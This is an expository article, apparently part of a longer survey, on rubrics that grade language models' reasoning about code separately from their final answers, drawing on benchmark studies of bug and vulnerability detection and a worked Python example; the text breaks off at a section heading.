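# Scoring the Reasoning of Language Models Separately from Their Answers: Rubrics for Code Analysis

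## Reasoning chains, final answers and rubrics

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. Programmers use these models to write code and to analyze it, for example to find out what a function does, whether it contains a fault, or whether an attacker could exploit it. The reply often includes both an answer and an explanation of how the model reached it. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models, have mostly scored only the answer. But a model can give the right answer about a piece of code and explain it wrongly, so some researchers now grade the explanation separately, sometimes with a rubric, which is a written set of grading criteria. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for code with criteria in four categories, which three experts applied to model-written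 reasoning for a benchmark called CodeRQ-Bench.

### Chains and answers

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) splits step-by-step reasoning into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives. The reasoning chain, also called a trace or chain of thought, is the series of steps the model writes before or alongside its answer. The final answer is the output that an ordinary benchmark scores, such as a verdict, a summary or a program.

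Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers, includes an example that asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning chain consists of three divisions with remainders: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The final answer is 21. An answer key that contains only the number 21 is enough to mark the final answer, but it can't be used to mark the three divisions.

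Li and colleagues define the grading problem in the same way. An evaluator receives a task description *q*, a reasoning chain *C* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) and the model's output *o*. It returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the reasoning, rather than the output, is to be correct.

The boundary between one step *s* and the next is less clear than the notation implies. Some methods split the chain at every sentence or blank line, and others use a language model to split it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the openly released model DeepSeek-R1, found that line breaks in that model's chains do not reliably match units of thought. The model's chains begin by defining the problem, then repeatedly re-examine earlier working, and end with a final decision.

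The boundary between chain and answer is usually easier to find. In the templates that *ThinkBrake* (2025) prints for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the reasoning sits between opening and closing "think" tags and the answer follows, so a short script can separate them. Commercial providers show less of the reasoning. Anthropic returns it in a separate block before the answer, but that block contains at most a summary written by a different model. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the block is empty unless the developer requests the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from the GPT-5.5 period, describes a similar arrangement in which the raw reasoning is hidden and a summary is available on request.

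An outsider grading such a model's reasoning can therefore use only the summary or any explanation the model writes in its reply. The grade applies to that text and may not apply to the hidden chain. Faithfulness, which is whether any written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, is a separate question.

### Three questions about code

Answers about code are attractive to score because a program can often do it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats whether the code runs and the tests pass as the natural check on a coding task. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a reported issue from a popular Python project and counts a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that passed before. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that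 at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, the scorer compares the model's verdict with a stored label and reports the share that match, which, like running tests, does not involve reading the reasoning chain.

Three tasks supply most of the examples in what follows, and in all of them the model analyses code that already exists.

One task is summarising a function, which means describing in ordinary language what it does. Li and colleagues started with 410 Python methods, each with a reference summary. They dropped every method under five lines, because trivial code takes little reasoning to summarise, and sampled 139 of the remaining 282. A summary has no single right wording, so matching it against a reference is less precise than running a test.

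Another task is deciding whether a program has a bug, given the program and a statement of the problem it attempts to solve. Li and colleagues drew 252 programs from DebugBench, a set of short exercise solutions into which GPT-4 had inserted faults. They left out programs whose only fault was a syntax error, since spotting those takes little reasoning. Half of the sample is buggy, so a model that always answered "buggy" would score 50%.

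The last task is deciding whether code has a security vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit. A common example in C is the use-after-free, in which the program releases a piece of memory and later reads or writes it through a pointer that still holds the old address. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested four models on 64 pairs of functions, each pairing a function that has a use-after-free with its patched version. The models' yes-or-no verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models named the right type of vulnerability in only 3% to 16% of the cases that had one.

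A bare yes is also of limited use to a developer, who has to decide whether the report is real and then write a patch. Both jobs require knowing where the fault lies and why it is a fault. The root cause is the fact about the code that makes it faulty or vulnerable. It can be harder to find in security work than in an exercise, because the model often sees only a slice of a large project. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, between 19% and 34% of the explanations relied on claims that could not be confirmed from the slice, such as claims about what another function does when the code calls it.

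### One grade or several

Rubrics come from education. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a rubric as a scoring instrument that combines criteria, which specify what to look at, with descriptions of work at each level of quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the spread of rubrics through research on language models, and separates rubrics for a model's final response from rubrics for its intermediate steps. Rubrics for reasoning chains are of the second kind, and people usually write them to catch correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

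Rubrics also differ in how many grades they produce. A holistic rubric yields one. The essay-marking form reproduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) asks a rater for a single mark from 1 to 6 that takes in the argument, the use of evidence, the organisation and the grammar together. Li and colleagues use a similar scale for code in the instructions to their automatic grader, which marks a chain from 1 to 10. A 6 or 7 stands for one moderate technical error or oversight, a 4 or 5 for a significant error that would affect the solution. A chain with a mark of 5 has something seriously wrong with it, but the number does not show whether the model misread a loop or drew the wrong conclusion from a loop it had read correctly. (The grader also returns a brief justification, which may or may not settle the matter.)

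An analytic rubric gives each criterion its own grade, either on a scale or as a yes-or-no verdict, which Chen and colleagues call atomic. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, uses only yes-or-no verdicts, and a model's score is the percentage of all verdicts that are yes. Other rubrics assign points to the criteria. *ExecRubrics* (2026) sets out a scheme in which the score is the sum of the points for the criteria a response satisfies, divided by the total positive points. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative points as penalties and keep the score between 0 and 1.

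Suppose a rubric for code summaries gives 5 points for stating the function's main purpose, 3 for covering its special cases and 2 for naming its return value, and subtracts 4 for describing behaviour the code does not have. A summary that states the purpose and covers the special cases, but omits the return value and invents a feature, scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. Someone who doubts this score can check each of the four verdicts against the code.

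That is the main advantage of scoring criteria separately, and Rao and Callison-Burch add others. Judging each criterion alone reduces the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on the others. Separate verdicts also show which criteria a grader handles badly, which a single overall mark would hide. When they had the model Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations, its verdict on factual accuracy matched the reference label 87% of the time, while on four criteria with graded scales it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time.

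Adding up the verdicts on each criterion can penalize one mistake twice. As *ExecRubrics* notes, a weighted sum assumes that the criteria contribute independently. In an explanation of code they often will not, since a model that misreads a loop is likely to reach the wrong conclusion about the code too.

### Who applies the criteria

A grader applies the criteria and, in Anthropic's classification, can be a program, a model or a person. Program graders, such as test suites, are fast and cheap and give the same result every time. They tend to reject valid work that does not fit the expected pattern, so they are poorly suited to grading free prose.

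A model grader is a language model instructed to score another model's work, a practice the research literature calls "LLM-as-a-judge". It can handle prose and open-ended tasks, but its verdicts can change between runs, and Anthropic advises checking them against human verdicts. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they are the standard for evaluating other graders. The three experts who labelled reasoning chains for CodeRQ-Bench worked independently, then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

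Real systems mix these methods. Li and colleagues published their benchmark with a model grader, the Irvine grader, which can search the web to check a technical claim before giving a mark. Hu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, rely more on programs. Their auditor makes the model under test fill in a structured record, with fields for the pointers it tracked, the operations that allocate or free memory, and the state of each pointer as it changes. A program then checks most of the fields against the source code, and a language model is used only where a check depends on meaning. Both teams named their tool VERA, so it is safer to tell the two apart by university.

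### Four dimensions and a running example

The CodeRQ-Bench rubric has specific rules for each task and groups them under four dimensions. In plain terms, the dimensions cover the following questions.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Has the model read the code correctly? |
| Analysis | Has it worked out correctly what the code does? |
| Conclusion | Does the explanation arrive at a definite answer that the code supports? |
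| Consistency | Do the claims in the explanation agree with one another? |

A short Python function is enough to try these questions on. It should return the last position of a value in a list, or −1 if the value is absent.

```python
def last_index(xs, value):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == value:
            return i
    return -1
```

Python numbers list positions from 0, so in the list [3, 5, 3] the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 2. The function should return 2, but it returns 0. The root cause is that the loop starts at the front and `return` ends the function at the first match. Looping from the back of the list would fix this. The fault is easy to miss in casual testing because the function gives the right result whenever the value occurs only once.

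Now suppose that two models each have to decide whether the function contains a bug, and give these replies.

> Explanation A: The function is buggy, because the loop skips the last element of the list.

> Explanation B: The loop runs forward through the list and returns at the first match. For the value 3 in [3, 5, 3] it gives 0. The function therefore correctly returns the last index.

Explanation A reaches the right verdict for a false reason. Stanford's teaching page *Python range() Function* shows that `range(6)` produces the numbers 0 to 5, which are the positions in a six-character string. Likewise, `range(len(xs))` covers every position in the list, including the last. A programmer who trusted the explanation and made the loop run one step longer would still get 0 for [3, 5, 3], but the function would now crash on any list that lacks the value.

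Explanation B describes the loop and the worked example correctly. Its last sentence contradicts both, because the value 3 first appears at position 0 and last appears at position 2. A benchmark that compares each verdict with the label "buggy" gives Explanation A full marks and Explanation B none.

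## Why a correct answer does not show that the reasoning was correct

The argument for scoring reasoning separately generalises from examples like Explanation A and depends on three premises. First, a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, so the answer score can miss errors in the reasoning. Second, people act on the reasoning as well as the answer, so those errors can do harm. Third, graders can find the errors, so a score for reasoning can be useful.

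### Four combinations

The answer and the reasoning can each be right or wrong. The table gives an example of each combination when the question is whether `last_index` contains a bug.

| | Correct reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "It returns at the first match, so [3, 5, 3] gives 0 instead of 2. Buggy." | "The loop skips the last element. Buggy." |
| Wrong answer | "It returns at the first match, so [3, 5, 3] gives 0 instead of 2. Not buggy." | "The loop starts from the back, so the first match it meets is the last in the list. Not buggy." |

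An answer score separates the top row from the bottom row, but gives both cells within a row the same mark.

In the bottom-left cell, the verdict contradicts the sentence before it. Hu and colleagues describe explanations like this, which identify a vulnerability step by step and then end with the verdict that the code is safe. Correct reasoning with a wrong answer is more natural when the answer is a program. A model asked to write `last_index` might correctly plan to search from the back and then write `range(len(xs) - 1, 0, -1)`. Python leaves out the end value of a range, so the loop never checks position 0, and the program misses a value that occurs only at the front of the list.

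Explanation B is harder to place because only its last inference is wrong. A grader who requires every step to be right would put it in the bottom-right cell, while one who checks only whether the model read the code correctly might put it in the bottom-left. Published figures depend partly on which standard the researchers used.

### How often the answer and the reasoning disagree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied models that write code in *Are They All Good?* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 the same 341 tasks: 230 Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench. Each model produced a reasoning chain and a program for every task, which gave 1,023 pairs. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests, and human annotators judged the chains. Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%)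 had a faulty chain. All 25 were CoderEval solutions by Gemini or o1.

Some correct reasoning chains also led to failing programs. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 18.5%, but their results table gives 56 out of 241, which is 23.2%. Of these 56 failures, 44 were on the feature requests, which involve changes to large existing projects, where much can go wrong even after a sound plan. The researchers attribute the gap between correct reasoning and working code mainly to models not following their own steps.

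There are two reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. First, the annotators had the reference solution and the error messages when they judged the chains behind failing programs, so a failed test may have made a chain look worse than it was. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, their verdicts match the test results exactly, with 70 correct chains behind 70 passing programs and 160 faulty chains behind 160 failing ones. Second, Zhang and colleagues trace 53.6% of the problems in the chains behind failing programs to the task description. One task was to remove the trailing path separator from each string in a list, and the description did not cover strings that end in two separators. The model planned to remove both, and it seems harsh to call that bad reasoning even if the tests expected only one to be removed.

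Disagreement was more common in a study of vulnerability reports. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired vulnerable code with its patched version for 114 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from real projects, giving 228 samples. Ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 to Grok 4, judged every sample under two prompts. The basic prompt supplied the code and its context, and the other also named the type of vulnerability to look for. Each of the 4,560 outputs contained a yes-or-no verdict and a statement of the root cause.

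GPT-5 then labelled each stated root cause a match or a mismatch with a reference that human experts had verified. A root cause was a mismatch if it attributed the vulnerability to the wrong variable, function or check, or if it was too generic to connect to the code, but not if it differed only in wording. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a mismatched root cause. The share was 34.6% under the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of vulnerability.

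A model grader makes mistakes, so Lu and colleagues had experts check 400 of its labels, 200 matches and 200 mismatches. The grader had scored correct reasoning low in 9% of the mismatches and wrong reasoning high in 1.5% of the matches. If the same rates hold among the correct verdicts, the reasoning was correct in about 65 of the 725 mismatches and wrong in about 25 of the 1,669 matches. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasoning from 30.3% to about 28.6%, so they make little difference to the result.

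More importantly, the 30.3% is a share of all correct verdicts, including those on patched code that a model correctly called safe. Under each prompt, ten models judged 114 vulnerable samples, which makes 1,140 outputs on vulnerable code. Lu and colleagues count 1,172 correct verdicts under the basic prompt and 1,222 under the other, so some must be for patched code. It is unclear what a wrong root cause means when the fault is gone, and the paper's own scheme for combining verdicts with reasoning ignores the reasoning in these cases. The share of correct vulnerability reports that identify the wrong cause could therefore be higher or lower than 30.3%, and the published totals are not enough to determine it.

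The counts from both studies fit the four combinations. The last two figures for Lu and colleagues follow by subtraction from their total of 2,846 mismatches.

| | Zhang and colleagues (programs) | Lu and colleagues (verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reasoning | 185 | 1,669 |
| Correct answer, faulty reasoning | 25 | 725 |
| Wrong answer, correct reasoning | 56 | 45 |
| Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | 757 | 2,121 |
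| Total | 1,023 | 4,560 |

A correct answer is still good evidence of correct reasoning in both columns. In the first, 88% of correct programs had a correct chain, against 7% of failing ones, and in the second, 70% did, against 2%. Separate scoring is justified if the answer leaves much about the reasoning uncertain, even when the two are related. How much is uncertain depends on how closely the grader checks the reasoning. Lu and colleagues checked only the root cause, so reasoning that matched could still contain wrong intermediate steps. The Carnegie Mellon audit checked those steps as well and found errors about equally often behind right and wrong verdicts.

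### Stronger models and harder problems

Stronger models are much less likely to reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict what Python programs from coding contests would return. Experts then labelled the reasoning behind each correct prediction without knowing which model had written it. They found flawed reasoning behind 55.1% of the correct predictions from Llama 3.2, 10.3% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder, and 0.2% of those from each of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

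On that benchmark, then, a strong model that answered correctly had almost always reasoned correctly. This is the best evidence against the first premise, but the contest programs were public before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out, so both models may have seen them in training. Their accuracy also fell by about 70 percentage points when the researchers rewrote loops without changing the programs' behaviour.

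Faulty reasoning behind correct answers is also more common on harder problems, and the clearest evidence for this is older work in mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest error in solutions by open Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for two harder sets, and 51.8% for the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. Models have improved enormously at mathematics since then, so the 51.8% figure is out of date. The rise with difficulty may well still hold, because it suggests that models reach right answers through faulty reasoning when problems are near the limit of what they can do. If so, a low rate on an easy benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on harder work.

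A model's reasoning can vary in quality even when almost all its answers are correct. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions of technical terms. GPT-5.2 spotted nearly the same share with its reasoning mode on (96.1%) as with it off (96.2%), but its explanations were almost always correct with the mode on, and some were wrong with it off.

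### The arithmetic of guessing

A model can easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly without sound reasoning. Suppose a model understands 40% of cases, always answers those correctly, and guesses at random on the rest. It gets half of the remaining 60% right, for a total score of 70%. Guesses therefore account for 30 of every 70 correct answers, or about 43%.

In general, if the model understands a share *k* of the cases, its accuracy *a* is

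*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

and the lucky share of its correct verdicts is

((1 − *k*) / 2) / *a* = (1 − *a*) / *a*.

If a model either works out the correct verdict or flips a coin between two options, it should make about as many lucky guesses as wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts that are luck can then be estimated from accuracy alone. At 60% accuracy, 40% of all verdicts are wrong and about another 40% are lucky, so about two thirds of the correct verdicts are luck. At 90% accuracy, the share is about 11%.

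A model that answers "vulnerable" whenever it fails to understand the code gets the same 70% as one that guesses at random in those cases, provided that half of them are vulnerable. Some models seem to behave roughly like this. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt labeled more than 80% of the vulnerable samples as vulnerable but named the right root cause in fewer than 10%.

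Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut reasoning, in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid chain to go with it. Such a guess may draw on surface features of the code and be right more often than chance. Because models can fall between understanding the code and guessing at random, the formula is best read as a reference point rather than an estimate for any particular model. It does suggest one reason why Zhang and colleagues found less faulty reasoning behind correct answers than Lu and colleagues did: a program is much less likely to pass a set of tests by luck than a yes-or-no verdict is to be right by luck.

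### What people do with an explanation

Lu and colleagues give the example of a C function that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. The function could read past the end of a buffer because of a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a set number of characters. If the source text is at least that long, `strncpy` does not add the zero byte that marks the end of a string, so code that reads the string later can run past the buffer. Claude's report attributed the vulnerability to a different call, `sprintf`, which it said wrote without checking the bounds. It described the use of `strncpy` as a partial protection and "good practice".

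The benchmark would record a success, but a developer who trusted this report would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the vulnerability in place. The explanation is arguably worse than none, because a developer given only the verdict would have no reason to rule out `strncpy`.

It is less certain how often developers follow a wrong explanation, since most of the research concerns code suggestions. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. In one, 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT set up to recommend MD5, an insecure method, and warnings did not stop them from relying on it too much. In another, 47 participants used an AI assistant and wrote less secure code on four of five tasks while rating it as more secure. But in a third, with 25 participants, GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. Together, these results make it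 plausible that people would accept a confident but wrong root cause, although none of the experiments tested this directly.

Some tools also exist mainly to supply explanations. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes a code editor plugin that sends a conventional security scanner's warning and the surrounding code to GPT-4, then displays the model's explanation beside the warning. The scanner has already flagged the problem, so the language model adds only the explanation.

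The premise is weaker for code generation. If a program passes thorough tests and nobody reads its chain, a faulty step in the chain may do no harm. The 25 faulty chains that Zhang and colleagues found behind passing programs matter mostly to someone who wants to learn from the chain, reuse the plan or predict the model's performance on the next task.

### Whether graders can find the errors

Human experts can find faulty reasoning fairly consistently, at least with some help. Researchers often measure this consistency with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance that equals 1 when two people always agree. Annotators reached 0.85 in the study by Lu and colleagues and 0.82 in the first round of the study by Zhang and colleagues. Agreement was harder to reach on Olympiad mathematics. Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three of them agreed, up to a maximum of five, and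 still had to discard about 30% of the solutions, even though the experts had reference solutions.

Results for model graders range from very good to very poor. GPT-5 made few mistakes as a grader in Lu and colleagues' study. But when Zhang and colleagues tested three models on CoderEval, each found only 0.6% to 9% of the faulty reasoning chains. A debate, in which one model attacked the chain, another defended it and a third decided, raised this to between 29% and 44%. GPT-5 probably did better partly because it could compare each explanation with a verified root cause, which is much easier than finding an error unaided. The third premise therefore holds best on benchmarks where someone has already worked out the right explanation.

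### Slips that later steps repair

One objection is that a wrong step does not always make a chain of reasoning unsound. Current models often go back over their work, and a programmer who misreads a loop, then notices and corrects the mistake, has reasoned well. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes this point. If a model never revises anything, a single error carries through to the end, and a chain is correct only if every step is. If the model can backtrack, a chain may contain errors that are later corrected and still be sound.

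This is a good reason not to mark a chain down for a mistake it later corrects. It may also mean that some older figures are too high, since *ProcessBench* records the earliest error and has no separate category for errors the model later fixed. It does not explain the result of Lu and colleagues, whose grader checked only the root cause the model finally gave.

There is also evidence that models sometimes correct the answer without correcting the reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the chains of four open models and let them continue. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error remained in the chain, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected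 it in 43% of cases on the same problems and 82% on harder ones. When the error is left uncorrected, the right answer does not follow from the written calculation.

But planted errors are artificial. In unaltered chains, Phan and colleagues found a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first step is wrong, the final answer usually is too. These findings support the objection's conclusion for mathematics, but they count against repair as the reason. Mathematical answers are hard to get right by accident, so unrepaired errors tend to produce wrong answers, which lower the answer score. A yes-or-no verdict on code is easier to get right by accident because there are only two possible answers.

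### Harder tests of the answer

Another objection is that verdicts are too easy to get right, so tests should ask for more, such as the faulty line, a second verdict on the patched version, or an input that triggers the fault. Such tests do help, and asking for the faulty line would have exposed the error in the report that blamed `sprintf`.

Checking the location would not have exposed Explanation A. Someone who wrongly believes that the loop skips the last element will still point to the correct line, `for i in range(len(xs)):`, which is the one a programmer would change to make the search run from the back.

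A strict answer test can also reject a good explanation. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), models had to decide whether a program was valid and, if not, cite the rule it broke from a numbered list. One model spotted that a program computed a remainder with a divisor of zero, but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, the one in the answer key. It got no credit, although its explanation was essentially right.

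Patched pairs reduce the credit a model gets for guessing. The model must judge both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly, and two coin flips do that only a quarter of the time. The model that understands 40% of cases and guesses on the rest now scores 40% + 15% = 55%, and lucky guesses fall from 43% to 27% of its successes. A model that says "vulnerable" whenever it can't tell gets no pairs right by luck. But a model can judge both versions correctly and still be wrong about what the patch changed. Lu and colleagues found that even strong models reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

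Tests that run the code are the most convincing, but they can also pass for the wrong reason. *CyberBinGym* (2026) includes a test of how a program exits when it receives the model's input, but this does not establish which vulnerability caused a crash. In one case, an AI agent concentrated on a path that ended in a failed internal check, while another agent found the intended memory fault. Passing the crash test can make a model stick more firmly to the wrong hypothesis.

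*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that requires a working exploit. The agent has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without authorisation. Retrieving the secret is not enough to count as a success, because the agent might have used a different, easier vulnerability. A second model therefore reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether the agent used the intended one.

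Tests like these also cover only some of the work. They need code that runs, whereas Hu and colleagues audit explanations of code slices, which a model can analyse without a complete build of the project. Safe code has no fault to locate or exploit, so a model can support a correct verdict of "not vulnerable" only with an explanation.

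## How the four-part rubric and others like it are built

Grading an explanation of code requires deciding what a good one must contain. Li and colleagues took their four dimensions from research on how people reason. Other researchers have built their rubrics differently, and they disagree mainly about how closely the criteria should fit each question and whether a person or a model should write them.

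### Where the four dimensions come from

Li and colleagues trace comprehension, analysis and conclusion to the mathematician George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* divides problem solving into four stages: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Each stage has questions for the solver to ask, such as "What is the unknown? What are the data?" at the start and "Can you check the result? Can you check the argument?" at the end.

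The rubric follows this scheme loosely. Its comprehension dimension matches the stage of understanding fairly well, if the code counts as the data. Analysis and conclusion together have to cover planning and execution, but Li and colleagues do not explain how, and none of their rules concerns whether the model chose a sensible method. No dimension covers looking back, so a model that decides `last_index` is buggy and then confirms this by working through [3, 5, 3] earns nothing extra for the check.

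Some of the looseness is reasonable, because Pólya was advising people who were still working on a problem, whereas a grader sees only the finished text. But such a loose connection to Pólya doesn't give the rubric much support. Whether these are the right dimensions for code depends on how well they sort real explanations.

The rubric's idea of consistency comes from psychology. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi, in *Reasoning from inconsistency to consistency* (2004), proposed that people test a set of statements by trying to imagine one situation in which all of them are true. If they can't, they judge the set inconsistent. The theory also covers how people then give up one of the statements and explain how the conflict arose, but the rubric uses only the part about detecting a conflict.

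In a companion article, *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (2004), the same psychologists, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, consider three claims about a nuclear reactor: if it is intact, it is safe; if it is safe, there is no graphite outside it; and it is intact and there is graphite outside it. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. A contradiction in an explanation therefore shows that at least one claim is wrong but not which one, so the grader has to check the claims against the code.

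The article also gives a reason to doubt that human graders will catch every contradiction. According to the theory, people picture what is true in a situation and tend to forget what is false in it. On six kinds of puzzle designed to exploit this habit, participants judged consistency correctly 27% of the time, against 86% on control puzzles. These percentages probably don't carry over from logic puzzles to code reviews. But the errors were systematic, which is worrying because if three annotators all tend to make the same mistake, they will agree on the wrong judgment.

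### How three experts labelled the chains

The three annotators wrote guidelines together, then labelled the chains independently. When a disagreement exposed an unclear rule, they revised the rule and labelled the affected chains again. They repeated this until they agreed on every chain's label. The published guidelines contain 13 rules for summaries and 13 for bug detection.

The sample sizes, 139 summaries and 252 bug-detection cases, follow from a target of 90% confidence and a 5% margin of error. In about nine samples out of ten, a percentage measured on the sample should fall within five points of the percentage for the whole pool. The bug-detection pool contained 3,492 programs. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning chains for both samples.

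Li and colleagues took the chains for code generation and their labels from *Are They All Good?*, a 2025 study that compared reasoning chains with the programs they led to. Only part of that study's data was public, so CodeRQ-Bench includes only the chains by DeepSeek-R1.

| Dataset | Task | Model that wrote the chains | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval-RE | Summarising | GPT-4o | 112 | 27 | 81% |
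| DebugBench-RE | Bug detection | GPT-4o | 153 | 99 | 61% |
| CoderEval-RE | Writing functions | DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 160 | 30% |
| SWEbench-RE | Changing large projects | DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 90 | 19% |

### What the agreement figures mean

Before discussion, the annotators disagreed on 4.32% of the summary chains and 3.57% of the bug-detection chains, or 6 and 9 chains respectively. Low disagreement can be misleading when one label is much more common. Two annotators who each marked 95% of chains correct at random would still agree about 90% of the time.

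Kappa corrects for this. If *P* is the share of pairs of judgments that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Li and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which works for three or more.

The figure for the summaries can be reconstructed from the published counts. When three people choose between two labels, any disagreement is two against one, so one of the three possible pairs still agrees and two do not. With 6 such chains out of 139,

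*P* = 1 − (6/139) × (2/3) ≈ 0.971.

About 81% of the final labels are "correct". If the first-round labels had roughly the same split, two labels drawn at random would match with probability

*P*ₑ ≈ 0.806² + 0.194² ≈ 0.687.

This gives κ ≈ (0.971 − 0.687) / (1 − 0.687) ≈ 0.91, and the same calculation for bug detection gives 0.95. Both match the published values.

Both values are very high, but they measure agreement only on whether the chain is correct overall. Li and colleagues give no separate figures for the four dimensions, and two annotators may well have often rejected the same chain for different reasons. The annotators also wrote the rules and discussed them at length, so the figures are weak evidence that a newcomer with only the written rules would assign the same labels.

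### What the labels leave out

The published labels in CodeRQ-Bench mark each chain only as correct or incorrect. They can therefore show whether an automatic grader separates good chains from bad ones, but not whether the grader can tell a misread loop from a contradiction. Anyone who wants scores on the four dimensions has to apply the rules to the chains again.

It is also unclear how 13 verdicts become one mark, because the guidelines include no weights or threshold. Every rule requires or forbids something in the reasoning, so on a literal reading one breach makes a chain incorrect. But one of the rules for summaries forbids irrelevant analysis, and it would be strange to call a chain incorrect because of a harmless digression.

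The rules cover only summaries and bug detection. The 341 code-generation chains, nearly half of the benchmark's 732, keep their labels from the earlier study. For the 230 CoderEval chains, those labels exactly match whether the program passed its tests, so a grader that predicted test results perfectly would get a perfect score on that dataset without assessing the reasoning.

Li and colleagues generated the new chains with GPT-4o, which they chose for its capability and low cost. The 61% and 81% in the table therefore describe a model from 2024 and shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones. The style of the chains may matter more than the model's age. One example they print is laid out like a finished report, with headings such as "Edge Cases". A rule against contradicting earlier claims suits a chain like that, but taken literally, it would fail a newer model that openly corrects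 its own mistake.

### A single scale for students

Computing teachers had to grade explanations of code before language models could write them. In *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020) scored 10,024 answers by university students to 52 questions. Each question showed a short piece of code and asked for a description of its purpose. They started with a four-category scale and found it too unreliable. The answers varied in three ways at once: how correct they were, how ambiguous they were, and whether they described the code's purpose or just went through it line by line.

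That seems to call for three scores. Chen and colleagues rejected this, partly because it would take too long and partly because many of the distinctions didn't matter to them. If an answer is badly wrong, a teacher has little reason to care whether it is also ambiguous. They used a single scale from 0 to 6 instead. For code that subtracts *y* from every element of a list *x*, "Decreases every value in x by y" scores 6. Saying that the code "decreases scale" of *x* by *y* scores 3, because it might mean subtraction or division. Saying that the code sets every element to −*y* scores 2, because it recognises that the same thing happens to each element but gets the operation wrong.

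This is a fair challenge to the four-part rubric. If a model has completely misread the code, separate marks for its analysis and conclusion may add little. But the argument is stronger for course grades than for research on models, which often aims to find out what went wrong.

The two developers of the scale trained five other people to use it, with examples and two rounds of practice, so their test of reliability was harder than the one for CodeRQ-Bench. Two annotators scored each answer independently, and a third scored it if their scores differed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but, on a numerical scale, counts close scores as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. The median alpha across the 52 questions was 0.775, just under the usual threshold of 0.8, and 22 questions exceeded it.

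On one question, the two annotators' agreement was worse than chance. The code printed the integers in a list, each on its own line. When an answer didn't mention the separate lines, one annotator consistently gave it 3 and the other 6. Both applied the scale sensibly, but the scale refers only to "key ideas", and they disagreed about whether the line breaks were a key idea.

### General and specific criteria

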